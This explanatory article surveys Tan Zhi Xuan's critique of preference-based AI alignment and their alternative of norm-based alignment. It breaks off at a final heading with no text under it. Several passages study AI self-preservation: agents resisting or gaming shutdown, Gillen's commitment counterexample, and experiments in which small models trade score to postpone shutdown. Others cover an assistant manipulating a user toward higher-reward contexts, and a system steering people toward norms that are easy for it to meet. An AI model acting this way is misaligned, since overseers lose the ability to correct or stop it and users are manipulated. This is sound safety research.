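# Tan Zhi Xuan's critique of preference-based AI alignment and work on Bayesian inverse planning

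## Tan Zhi Xuan and the preference-based view of alignment

Tan Zhi Xuan is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS) who works on AI alignment, which means making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Xuan completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (in 2025, according to NUS), advised by Vikash Mansinghka and Joshua Tenenbaum. In August 2025 they became an assistant professor at NUS, where they lead the Cooperative Intelligence and Systems lab. They publish as Tan Zhi-Xuan. In their philosophical work, Xuan argues that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree to. In their technical work, they build probabilistic models of how people reason and choose, so that a machine can infer people's goals, values and norms from what they do and say.

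Xuan mainly criticizes what *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preferentism, a cluster of views that treat human preferences as the basis of human values, of rational choice and of what AI should be aligned with. Preferentism draws on serious mathematics, and its holders have reasons for choosing it.

### From preferences to utility

A preference, in the economist's sense, is just a ranking. Someone who would take tea over coffee prefers tea, and the definition leaves out why. Since most choices have uncertain results, the ranking has to cover gambles as well as certainties. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what follows if such a ranking meets four conditions, or axioms. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them roughly like this:

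- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. No pair is beyond comparison.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of some third thing C dilutes both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C beats B, and some other gamble between A and C loses to it. Nothing is so good or so bad that no probability can offset it.

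According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if they had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and always chose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In expected utility theory, choosing rationally means choosing this way.

The utility numbers come from the gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk imagine a person who likes bananas most, coconuts least and strawberries somewhere in between. A banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. The person chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. The utility of a strawberry is the value of s at which the person is indifferent between the two. If s is 90%, strawberries are nearly as good as bananas; if it is 10%, they are barely better than coconuts. An even chance of a strawberry or an apple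 then has a utility exactly halfway between those of the two fruits, because the person is indifferent between each fruit and its own banana gamble. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. The person only chooses as if they were using these numbers, and the theorem doesn't require them to have the numbers in their head.

### Why capable agents seem bound to maximise

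In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) describes how AI adopted this idea at its founding. The new field needed a notion of intelligence and settled on rationality, meaning that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to achieve the goals it has been given. The coherence arguments go beyond this design choice and aim to show that a sufficiently capable agent will end up maximising expected utility whatever its designers intended.

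They work by showing what happens to an agent that breaks the rules. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It holds A, and pays a trader a penny to swap it for C, which it prefers. It then pays another penny to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has what it started with, minus three pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle, which is called a money pump. A Dutch book is the equivalent for beliefs. Suppose someone pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather.

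Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend this way, because an agent that cannot compare two things has not obviously made a mistake. But an agent that cannot rank A against B, or B against a slightly worse version of A, has no reason to refuse either swap. It may well trade A for B and then B for the worse A, ending up with less than it started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 defence of the axioms, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat as the most extensive, begins with a money pump for completeness and then uses completeness to derive the other three.

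An AI clever enough to notice a sure loss has good reason to repair the preferences that caused it, and once it has repaired them all, the theorem applies to it. Researchers such as Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore expected advanced AI to behave like an expected utility maximiser. If they were right, alignment means giving the machine the right utility function, and there is little point in designing for any other kind of agent. Xuan rejects this argument, starting with its assumption that preferences are complete, but it explains why so many careful people framed alignment in terms of utility functions.

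### Learning preferences from behaviour

Nobody can write down a human utility function, so the machine has to learn one, and the obvious evidence is what people choose. People make mistakes, though. Russell's example is a lost game of chess: a machine that took the loser to be perfectly rational would conclude that the loser wanted to lose. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, a model of noisy choice in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen:

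P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice c, E[U(c)] is the expected utility of that choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options whose utilities differ by one unit, the person chooses the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. When β is above zero, the model makes big mistakes rarer than small ones, which is at least roughly true of people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace the model, but they grant that it has both practical and theoretical attractions. For instance, of all the distributions that match certain constraints from observed behaviour, it makes the fewest additional assumptions.

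Inverse reinforcement learning applies this to whole courses of action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores each step of behaviour, and searches for the behaviour with the highest total. The inverse method takes a person's observed actions and finds a reward function that would make those actions likely if the person were approximately maximising the total. A machine can then pursue that reward on the person's behalf.

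Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. The model produces two answers to the same prompt and a human rater picks one. Engineers fit a reward function, which scores answers, to many thousands of these choices. They assume that the rater is more likely to pick the higher-scoring answer, and that the choice becomes more predictable as the gap between the scores grows. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. A later method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model but still learns from preference data.

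Russell's own proposal, the clearest statement of the whole programme, began as a criticism of giving machines fixed objectives. He thinks people will state those objectives wrongly and a capable machine will keep pursuing the wrong ones. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

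Russell defines both preferences and behaviour broadly. Preferences are "among lotteries over complete futures", so they can include a person's whole idea of how the world should go. Behaviour includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction and even social structures. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* explains why it uses the word "preferences". The word "values" suggests that engineers mean to install their own morality, whereas the aim is for the machine to predict which life each person would prefer.

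The assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. A human and a robot share one reward function, which the robot must maximise although only the human knows it. Under certain assumptions, the robot then has no incentive to stop the human from switching it off. If the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwanted, so being off better serves the robot's own objective. This makes the approach attractive, because a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, reported that an assistance-game solver could work out what a player was building in Minecraft and help with it, but conceded that nothing of the kind was ready to replace ChatGPT.

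### Adding people together

All this concerns one person. For many people, preferentism relies on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It makes three assumptions. Each individual's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So does the ranking made on behalf of the group. And the two connect through a Pareto condition: if everyone finds two gambles equally good, the group ranking treats them as equally good as well. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

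U = Σ wᵢUᵢ

where Uᵢ is the utility function of person i and wᵢ a fixed weight. (A constant may come on top, which changes no ranking.)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain this result with an example. Ann's favourite fruit is apples, Bob's is strawberries, and both like coconuts least. A coin toss decides what they get under each of two schemes. In the first, heads gives both their favourite and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each has the same even chance of getting their favourite in both schemes, so by the Pareto condition the schemes are equally good. It follows that the value of pleasing both equals the value of pleasing Ann alone plus the value of pleasing Bob alone.

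The theorem does not say what the weights should be, or even require them to be positive. Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the group may rank the options in the opposite order from the sociopath. A stronger Pareto condition, under which the group must prefer an option whenever everyone does, rules that out. Pitis also notes that the theorem assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. It fails when people disagree about the facts as well as about what they want, unless the aggregating agent imposes its own probabilities on all of them.

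Within those limits, the result is robust. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that a rule that only nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions still stays close to a weighted sum. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about the proposal to align AI with what humanity would want on reflection, warns that any method other than adding up utilities can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for everyone. Xuan's objections to aggregation have to address this problem.

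### The four theses, and who holds them

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Xuan wrote with Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton and which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024, sorts this material into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is, approximately, the maximising of preference satisfaction, and a utility or reward function can represent the preferences.
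2. Rational agency is the maximising of expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with several people acts so as to maximise the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

The paper calls these a cluster of views rather than a unified theory, and claims that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of them. Someone can therefore hold some of these views without holding them all. Russell himself lists as open problems that people act against their own preferences, that those preferences change, and that some people's preferences are evil. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still builds on his three principles but calls for incomplete preferences,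 which the first von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom forbids.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* to see whether the label fits the field. They started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two annotators read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles.

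Those are large majorities, but the sample favours them. All four seed papers belong to the RLHF line of work, and papers that cite RLHF papers will mostly be about learning from preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the 87% is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into the method. They also name Xuan's critique as one of their starting points, so the review is a sympathetic test of it. Agreement between annotators was also uneven. Smart and colleagues report an average of around 85%, which is close to the figures for the question about preferences and principles (85.5%) and the one about utility (84.2%). But agreement on whether a paper defines value at all was 75%, and the average across all the questions in their table is about 70%. The review is good evidence that preferentism describes RLHF research up to 2024, but much weaker evidence about alignment research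 that does not start from human feedback.

In some of the reviewed papers, the focus on preferences was a conscious choice. In a 2018 paper, Jan Leike and colleagues presented reward modelling as neutral between ethical outlooks, given enough feedback. The 2022 paper that applied RLHF to GPT-3 explicitly stated that the model was aligned to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly labellers and researchers on the project, and not to human values in any broader sense.

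Smart and colleagues also cite a finding that seems to support the coherence arguments. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that as language models become more capable, their choices conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory, which those arguments predict. Smart and colleagues reply that this is unsurprising, because developers train these models by methods that already assume the axioms. Both explanations are consistent with the trend, and distinguishing them would require studying capable models that had never had preference training.

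## The argument against preferences and expected utility

### What a single number leaves out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with the reward function, whose scores for single steps add up to the value of a whole course of behaviour, ξ:

U(ξ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is what the person does. Each reward depends only on the present state and action, so the past counts only if the state contains a record of it. Suppose someone hands a neighbour $50 on Friday. If they promised on Monday to repay a debt, they are keeping their word, and if they didn't, they are giving money away. The reward is the same either way unless the designer has included Monday's promise in Friday's state. A designer can do that for one promise, but has to know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

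A utility function over whole histories can score the promise and the payment together, but it is so flexible that behaviour barely constrains it. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a taste for apples would explain the purchases, but so would a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else. The second explanation would be useless for predicting next week's shopping.

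Neither kind of function can represent values that resist comparison. The paper's example is a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find neither option better without finding the two equally good. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, gives a test for the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may stay torn when a dollar is added to the egg. The person deciding whether to emigrate is probably torn in the same way, since a slightly bigger flat abroad wouldn't settle the matter. Giving each option a single number cannot represent this preferential gap, because if staying and leaving had the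 same utility, the bigger flat would make leaving the better option.

Gaps in people's preferences also distort the data that developers use to train chatbots, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who must choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the learner, since they may choose differently on different days. The learner then treats the inconsistent choices as errors, although they result from a gap.

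Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call utility functions approximate representations at best, but they grant that a perfectly faithful alternative, such as a list of every comparison a person would make, would be enormous and give little guidance in a new situation. They suggest compact replacements, such as a separate score for each value or a range of utilities instead of a single number. They also accept a single reward for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. The objection is much stronger against a reward function meant to cover a whole life.

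### Preferences as the product of reasons

A more faithful ranking would still leave out why a person prefers one thing to another, and a machine needs those reasons to predict what the person would want in a new situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons, many of which involve thick evaluative concepts, such as honesty or health, that both describe a thing and evaluate it. Applying one of these concepts can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an action was helpful, for instance, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it.

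The paper therefore models a decision in three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. Suppose Maya has a friend coming to dinner on Tuesday and can order pizza, make lentil soup or cook a slow stew.

- Evaluate: Maya judges the options separately for health, effort and how welcome they will make her friend feel. Soup is the healthiest, pizza takes the least effort and stew is the most welcoming.
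- Commensurate: she tries to weigh these judgments against each other. Soup is healthier and more welcoming than pizza and takes only half an hour, so she ranks it above pizza. Stew would please her friend most but use up her whole evening. She can't say whether that is worth it, so she leaves stew and soup unranked.
- Decide: she makes the soup, although her ranking would have allowed the stew as well.

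On Sunday Maya makes the same three judgments, but she has the whole day free, so she chooses stew. A machine that had learned how she makes and weighs these judgments would predict that choice, whereas a record of only "soup over stew" would lead it to predict soup.

A defender of utility functions could account for Sunday by making the day of the week an input, but this would still force a ranking of soup and stew on Tuesday and leave out Maya's reasons for the trade-off. The three-stage model, however, gives a machine more hidden parts to infer from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone may not reveal these parts, and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about evaluative words from human text. They do not test the model, so whether it predicts people better than a context-dependent utility function is an open question.

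### Money pumps and incomplete preferences

Preferentists can accept all this about people and still expect advanced AI to be different. The coherence arguments imply that gaps in preferences are a weakness that a clever enough agent would remove. Xuan's answer focuses on the money pump argument for completeness.

Let A be the Fabergé egg, A− the same egg with a small chip, and B the wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot rank B against either. In Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), A− is a "souring" of A, which means it is just like A but worse in some way the agent cares about. A trader offers the album for the perfect egg, and then the chipped egg for the album. The agent may accept both swaps and end up with a chipped egg when it could have kept the perfect one.

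Thornley replies that nothing forces the agent to make these trades. An agent with circular preferences wants every swap, but this agent's preferences only permit each one, so it can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the perfect egg for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the chipped egg. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one.

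The rule that the agent keeps the album applies only after it has turned down the perfect egg. If someone offered it the album or the chipped egg without that earlier choice, it could take either. So an agent that always follows the rule doesn't necessarily prefer the album to the chipped egg.

Gustafsson objects to this dependence on the past. His argument rests partly on the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen, which would make the rejected egg irrelevant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of Thornley's rule is a reason to doubt the principle, and conclude that rationality doesn't require completeness. Thornley makes a narrower claim about what advanced AI systems will do. The argument supports this claim better, because an AI that can follow the rule doesn't need complete preferences to avoid this loss, whatever the right theory of rationality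 is.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops the idea formally. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans. From the plans that are acceptable now, it picks any that none of the others beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that agents using the rule avoid sure losses, and extends the result to decisions under uncertainty.

Even if the axioms did bind every rational agent, an agent often couldn't compute the choices they require. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara showing that an agent can compute coherent choices in a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but has to approximate for a large class of others. This is only limited reassurance, because an agent that approximates can still be very capable. The best chess programs beat every human without computing perfect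 play.

The paper also argues that coherence alone predicts very little. An agent that does nothing maximises a utility function that ranks doing nothing highest. To predict that an AI will seek power or resist shutdown, researchers have to add assumptions about its utility function.

### Whether an agent would fill its own gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that even an agent that is safe from money pumps would do better by completing its preferences, which reverses a position Wentworth had defended four years earlier. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either, just as the agent above couldn't rank the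 album against either egg. John would veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. With a certain probability, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and with another, David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before, but sometimes get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom, which both want. Wentworth and Lorell think any agent with this pattern of gaps has the same reason to commit itself, or rewrite itself, until its preferences are complete. Among the weak points they acknowledge are that John and David think ahead when they sign but not when they trade, and that the contract may fail if the two men disagree about which offers are likely.

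Xuan replied that the argument works only where trades are reversible and opportunities to trade keep arising. In Xuan's version, John can be free, imprisoned or dead, and David can be alive or dead. The pair prefers John free to John imprisoned, but cannot rank an outcome in which only David dies against one in which only John dies. To copy the pizza contract, they would have to move from "John imprisoned, David dead" to "John dead, David alive", which is impossible because David is already dead. Xuan thinks many important choices are irreversible in this way, including how to live and what kind of society to live in.

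They also gave the case of two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one, where they expected bargaining to break down. That example is weaker, because castaways who fear a fight could agree to draw lots, which is the sort of randomised contract Wentworth and Lorell have in mind. In general, irreversibility rules out trading back and forth, but it doesn't stop an agent from committing itself before the irreversible step.

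### Keeping an assistant within its context

The dispute matters for design because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to use incomplete preferences in AI systems. Many existing programs can be contained without them. A route planner works on a limited problem for a limited time and does not represent its own existence, so it has no incentive to keep itself running. A general-purpose assistant that works across many tasks and understands its own situation is harder to contain.

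The obvious approach, letting the reward depend on the context, can give the assistant a motive to choose its contexts. Suppose the reward is R(s, c), where c might be the user's current instruction. Within each context the assistant does what the user asked, but if it also cares about its total reward across contexts, Σ R(sₜ, cₜ), it benefits from being in contexts with higher rewards. For example, if it gets 1 point per step for checking spelling and 0.3 for working on a tax return, ten steps give it 10 points for spelling but only 3 for tax, so it gains by persuading the user to forget about the tax return. Shutdown is the extreme case, a context in which the assistant never receives any reward again.

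To remove the motive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt Thornley's proposal in *The shutdown problem* to train agents to have incomplete preferences. They fix a schedule of contexts and when each begins, say five steps of spelling followed by five of tax. The assistant has complete preferences among courses of action that share this schedule, so it would rather do both jobs well than badly. It has no preference between courses of action with different schedules, such as ten steps of spelling and five of each, so it has nothing to gain by lobbying for the ten steps of spelling.

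A preference gap between two schedules removes an agent's reason to interfere, but the agent might still interfere arbitrarily unless it also follows a rule against giving something up to change the schedule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that incompleteness is the only way to achieve safety, and they say it is unclear how to engineer it at scale.

### Gillen's counterexample

In September 2024, shortly after the preprint appeared, the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen challenged this part of it in an exchange with Xuan on Twitter. Gillen argued that an agent following Thornley's rule would choose to complete its preferences if it could, as long as it could assign probabilities to its own future decisions. Xuan did not accept that step and thought the agent could simply plan ahead. Gillen answered that an agent's future actions are events in the world like any others.

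Gillen also doubted that Petersen's rule preserves anything useful, because an agent that has settled on a plan behaves just like one with complete preferences, and the designers could have picked those preferences themselves. Petersen had anticipated this worry and compared the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but both destinations were permissible when it set out. Xuan allowed that such an agent might count as having complete preferences once it has committed to a plan, but said those preferences would have to be over something other than courses of events.

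Gillen then gave the example of an agent that makes an observation, which is lucky 90% of the time and unlucky 10% of the time, and then either shuts down or carries on. Carrying on after a lucky observation (L) is better than carrying on after an unlucky one (U). Shutdown (S) gives a shorter run, so under the proposal the agent can't compare it with either. By default the agent shuts down half the time, whatever it observes. Now suppose it can commit beforehand to shutting down every time after an unlucky observation and 44.4% of the time after a lucky one.

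| Outcome | Default | With commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky, carries on (L) | 45% | 50% |
| Unlucky, carries on (U) | 5% | 0% |
| Shuts down (S) | 50% | 50% |
| – of which after a lucky observation | 45% | 40% |
| – of which after an unlucky observation | 5% | 10% |

The total chance of shutdown stays at 50%, and five percentage points move from U to L, so the agent seems to gain by its own standards. But the agent now uses shutdown as a tool, making it more likely after bad news and less likely after good news. Gillen left out the human who would normally press the button, but said that adding one would change nothing. The example doesn't depend on reversible or repeated trades, so Xuan's reply to Wentworth and Lorell doesn't cover it.

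Gillen described the commitment as better state by state, which isn't quite right, because only the overall odds improve. If the two policies use the same random draw, then wherever their results differ, one ends in shutdown and the other doesn't, and the agent cannot compare those outcomes. Decision theorists disagree about whether better overall odds oblige the agent to commit. Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that a rational agent must prefer the gamble with better odds even in cases like this. If they are right, Gillen's conclusion still holds.

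Xuan said they would think about the example and noted that Thornley already discusses similar cases, calling them "managing the news", and accepts them as a limitation. They remained unsure whether agents using Petersen's rule would fail in this way, but maintained that in some other cases complete preferences lead an agent to avoid shutdown and incomplete ones don't. Gillen had also objected to the paper's presentation of Petersen's argument as a formal development of Thornley's, saying that the two rules behave quite differently. Xuan replied that they hadn't known of any such difference when writing. Gillen then found that this objection rested on a misreading of a comment by Thornley and withdrew it, but did not withdraw the counterexample.

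### Training agents not to care when they stop

Researchers had already begun to train agents with such gaps in their preferences before Gillen and Xuan had this exchange. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent does best by varying the length and doing good work whichever length it picks. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to larger agents that collect coins on a grid, and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

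The next test was whether language models trained on simple choices between shorter and longer runs would give up points to postpone shutdown. In one prompt, a model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can change the odds to 30% and 70% by giving up one point in either case. This trade raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but makes the speech worse at each length, so a model that is neutral about when it stops should refuse. Before training, Qwen accepted such trades with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. Training lowered Qwen's figure to 0.30 and Llama's to 0.23. The share of prompts on which each model was more likely than not to accept fell from more than half to about 1% or less.

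These are encouraging results from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to change the odds of shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every run length. The tests don't cover changes of context, which Xuan's proposal needs, and they don't address Gillen's problem. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* defines a neutral agent as one that picks the option that is better given some run length and no worse given any other. This definition favours Gillen's commitment, because the commitment makes every long run a lucky one and leaves short runs unchanged.

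The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the method makes an agent give up too much. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an agent that can press a button to extend a two-step game to five steps. A neutral agent still chooses the short game half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one. He also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary, because an agent that cares about what people want should treat an urgent request to shut down as a reason to stop, as the robot does in the assistance game. That is a good reply if the agent does care about what people want. But Cullen and colleagues intend neutrality as a failsafe for agents whose training has gone wrong, and those agents are the least likely to respond as Thorstad hopes.

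### Preferences that change

All these proposals assume that the user's preferences are fixed. In practice, people adapt to what is available, learn what they enjoy and sometimes try to change their tastes, for instance by practising an art in order to appreciate it. Some of these changes are easy to accommodate. If a diner unknowingly orders a dish containing something they're allergic to, an assistant should go by what they would want if they knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this solution when a preference changes through learning or better reasoning.

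Deferring to the better-informed preference doesn't work when neither is better informed. For example, a lawyer is considering life in a monastery. She would dislike it now, but after ten years there she would hate to leave. An assistant will steer her away if it serves her present preferences and towards the monastery if it serves her later ones. Averaging her preferences over her life still leaves open how much each year should count. If the assistant serves whatever she wants at the time, it has a reason to change what she wants to something easier to provide.

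Russell's broad definition of preferences partly answers this. If preferences rank complete futures, they can include which changes a person would welcome in themselves. But the lawyer's ranking may be different in ten years, and the assistant still has to decide which ranking to follow.

Other people also shape what a person wants. A parent's preferences depend on a child's wellbeing, and a feminist's may include a wish to uphold a norm of equality. A utility function can take other people's utilities as inputs, but this gives no reason to treat a wish that comes from love differently from one that comes from years under a domineering family. Expected utility theory covers whether preferences are consistent and how to satisfy them, but not whether they are worth having. A perfectly consistent sadist satisfies every axiom, so any reason to refuse to help him must come from outside the theory.

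## Aligning AI with social roles and negotiated norms

Expected utility theory gives an AI system no reason to refuse to help a sadist. Xuan wants to align AI systems with normative standards that do give such a reason. These are the norms, rules and ideals by which people judge conduct in a given role. On this view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Xuan also wants the people a system affects to have a say in its standards.

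### From philosophical pluralism to social roles

In a 2020 talk, Xuan said that alignment researchers were drawing on a narrow range of philosophy. They tended to treat human motivation as a response to reward, rationality as maximising expected value, and ethics as a matter of outcomes. Xuan wanted them to consider other traditions, including Chinese and Buddhist thought. One of their examples was the Confucian idea of *li*, roughly ritual propriety. Game theorists usually explain norms as devices for coordinating what people already want. On one reading of the Confucians, norms instead shape what people value in the first place. A bow is only a convention, for example, but without some such convention nobody could express reverence. If so, AI alignment should start with norms rather than with learning each person's preferences and then balancing them.

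Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, thought designers needed only a system that would use common sense to carry out a particular task as they meant it. They didn't need to define the good, and could leave the choice of tasks to markets, governments and public pressure. Xuan answered that common sense includes social and moral common sense, so it may be about as hard to build as a definition of the good. Shah's best point was that a machine needs an almost perfect definition of "the good" if it optimises for it as hard as it can, but can manage with a rougher grasp if it optimises less hard. Xuan's later proposal partly addresses this, since following the norms of a role is less demanding than maximising the good.

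Xuan set out that proposal in a 2022 talk. They drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that people value things in many different ways. Someone may love a child, admire a painting and care about a friend, and each attitude calls for different conduct. Xuan also drew on T. M. Scanlon's idea that people owe it to each other to live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. The idea of roles came from Confucius, who told a ruler asking about government that lords, ministers, fathers and sons should each do what their position requires. Xuan didn't want the hierarchy of imperial China and thought people should define AI's roles for themselves. An energy grid might have to be fair as well as efficient, and a personal assistant might have to protect its user's privacy.

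Any instructions people give an AI system will have gaps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every case and relies on shared norms to fill the rest. Xuan extended the comparison from one principal to whole communities. A delivery robot has obligations to pedestrians as well as to its owner, so its specification is an incomplete social contract.

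Xuan also conjectured that agents that reason this way would be less inclined to seek power. Xuan borrowed a test from the economist John Roemer. A fisher on a shared lake asks whether she would be better off if everyone increased their catch by the same proportion, and if not, she doesn't increase hers. She doesn't have to care about the other fishers, because an empty lake would be bad for her too. Unlimited accumulation fails the test, but Xuan left open how to extend the test beyond simple games like this one.

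### Three levels of compliance

Xuan distinguished three levels at which a system might comply with a norm. For example, an AI system might book a public library's meeting rooms under the rule "one booking per person per week".

- Mere compliance means following the letter of the rule. Seven employees of one company each book the best room for a different evening, and the system lets them.
- Wilful compliance includes the terms that the rule leaves unspoken. The system infers that people who book for the same group count as one person, and refuses six of the seven bookings.
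- Enlightened compliance means following the principle behind the rule, which may involve revising the rule. The system notices that the rooms stand empty every morning while a teacher who has used up her booking turns students away. It suggests to the library board that the limit should apply only in the evenings, and keeps to the old rule until the board decides.

The board's decision matters because Xuan wants AI systems to help people revise norms without revising them on their own. Even suggesting norms carries a risk, because a system that has to follow the norms it proposes may steer people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. Xuan therefore thought it might be best for one system to propose norms and another to follow them.

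One commenter on the talk liked enlightened compliance but thought everything short of it was awful. Human rules work because the people following them have human habits, morals and limitations, and the same rules might fail in a society of octopuses. The rules on lobbying, for instance, may assume a balance between the power to persuade and the power to resist persuasion, and AI could upset that balance.

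Xuan replied that for some time AI would mostly help people with existing tasks, where existing norms or extensions of them would be enough, and that society could adjust the rules as it went. They conceded that a sudden shift to an automated economy would make the objection much stronger, though they thought it would make learning everyone's preferences harder still. The reply therefore depends on automation being gradual. In *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a late 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Xuan guessed that automating 50 to 80% of the existing industrial economy would take a decade or two, or more. But they saw much quicker progress on cognitive work, so society has less time to adjust the norms for that work.

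### The ideal of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a general-purpose assistant that has one user with the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants, or that the user wants the same things in every context. It also accepts that some choices are hard. It would help the lawyer who is considering life in a monastery find out what that life is like and leave the decision to her, without pretending to know which future is better. It lets the user's values change through reflection or experience but doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so if an angry user wants to hurt someone, it might try to calm the user and refuse to help.

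The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but it uses them as information about how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works in much this way. Raters usually judge which answer follows the instructions better, or which is more truthful or less harmful, rather than which they would like for themselves. Philosophers call what the raters judge goodness of a kind. Someone who hates poetry, for example, can still tell which of two poems is the better sonnet. On this view, OpenAI was wrong to describe its 2022 model as aligned to the preferences of a group of labellers, because the labellers' choices were evidence about a standard.

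This is a fair description of what developers ask raters to do, but a choice between two answers doesn't record which standard the rater applied. In the 2022 talk, Xuan had made a similar complaint about the reward model OpenAI used to make GPT-3 less toxic, which learned only which outputs people ranked as better or worse. A screenwriter might want toxic lines for a villain, and a single ranking mixes up this kind of "better" with all the others.

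### Why not add up everyone's preferences

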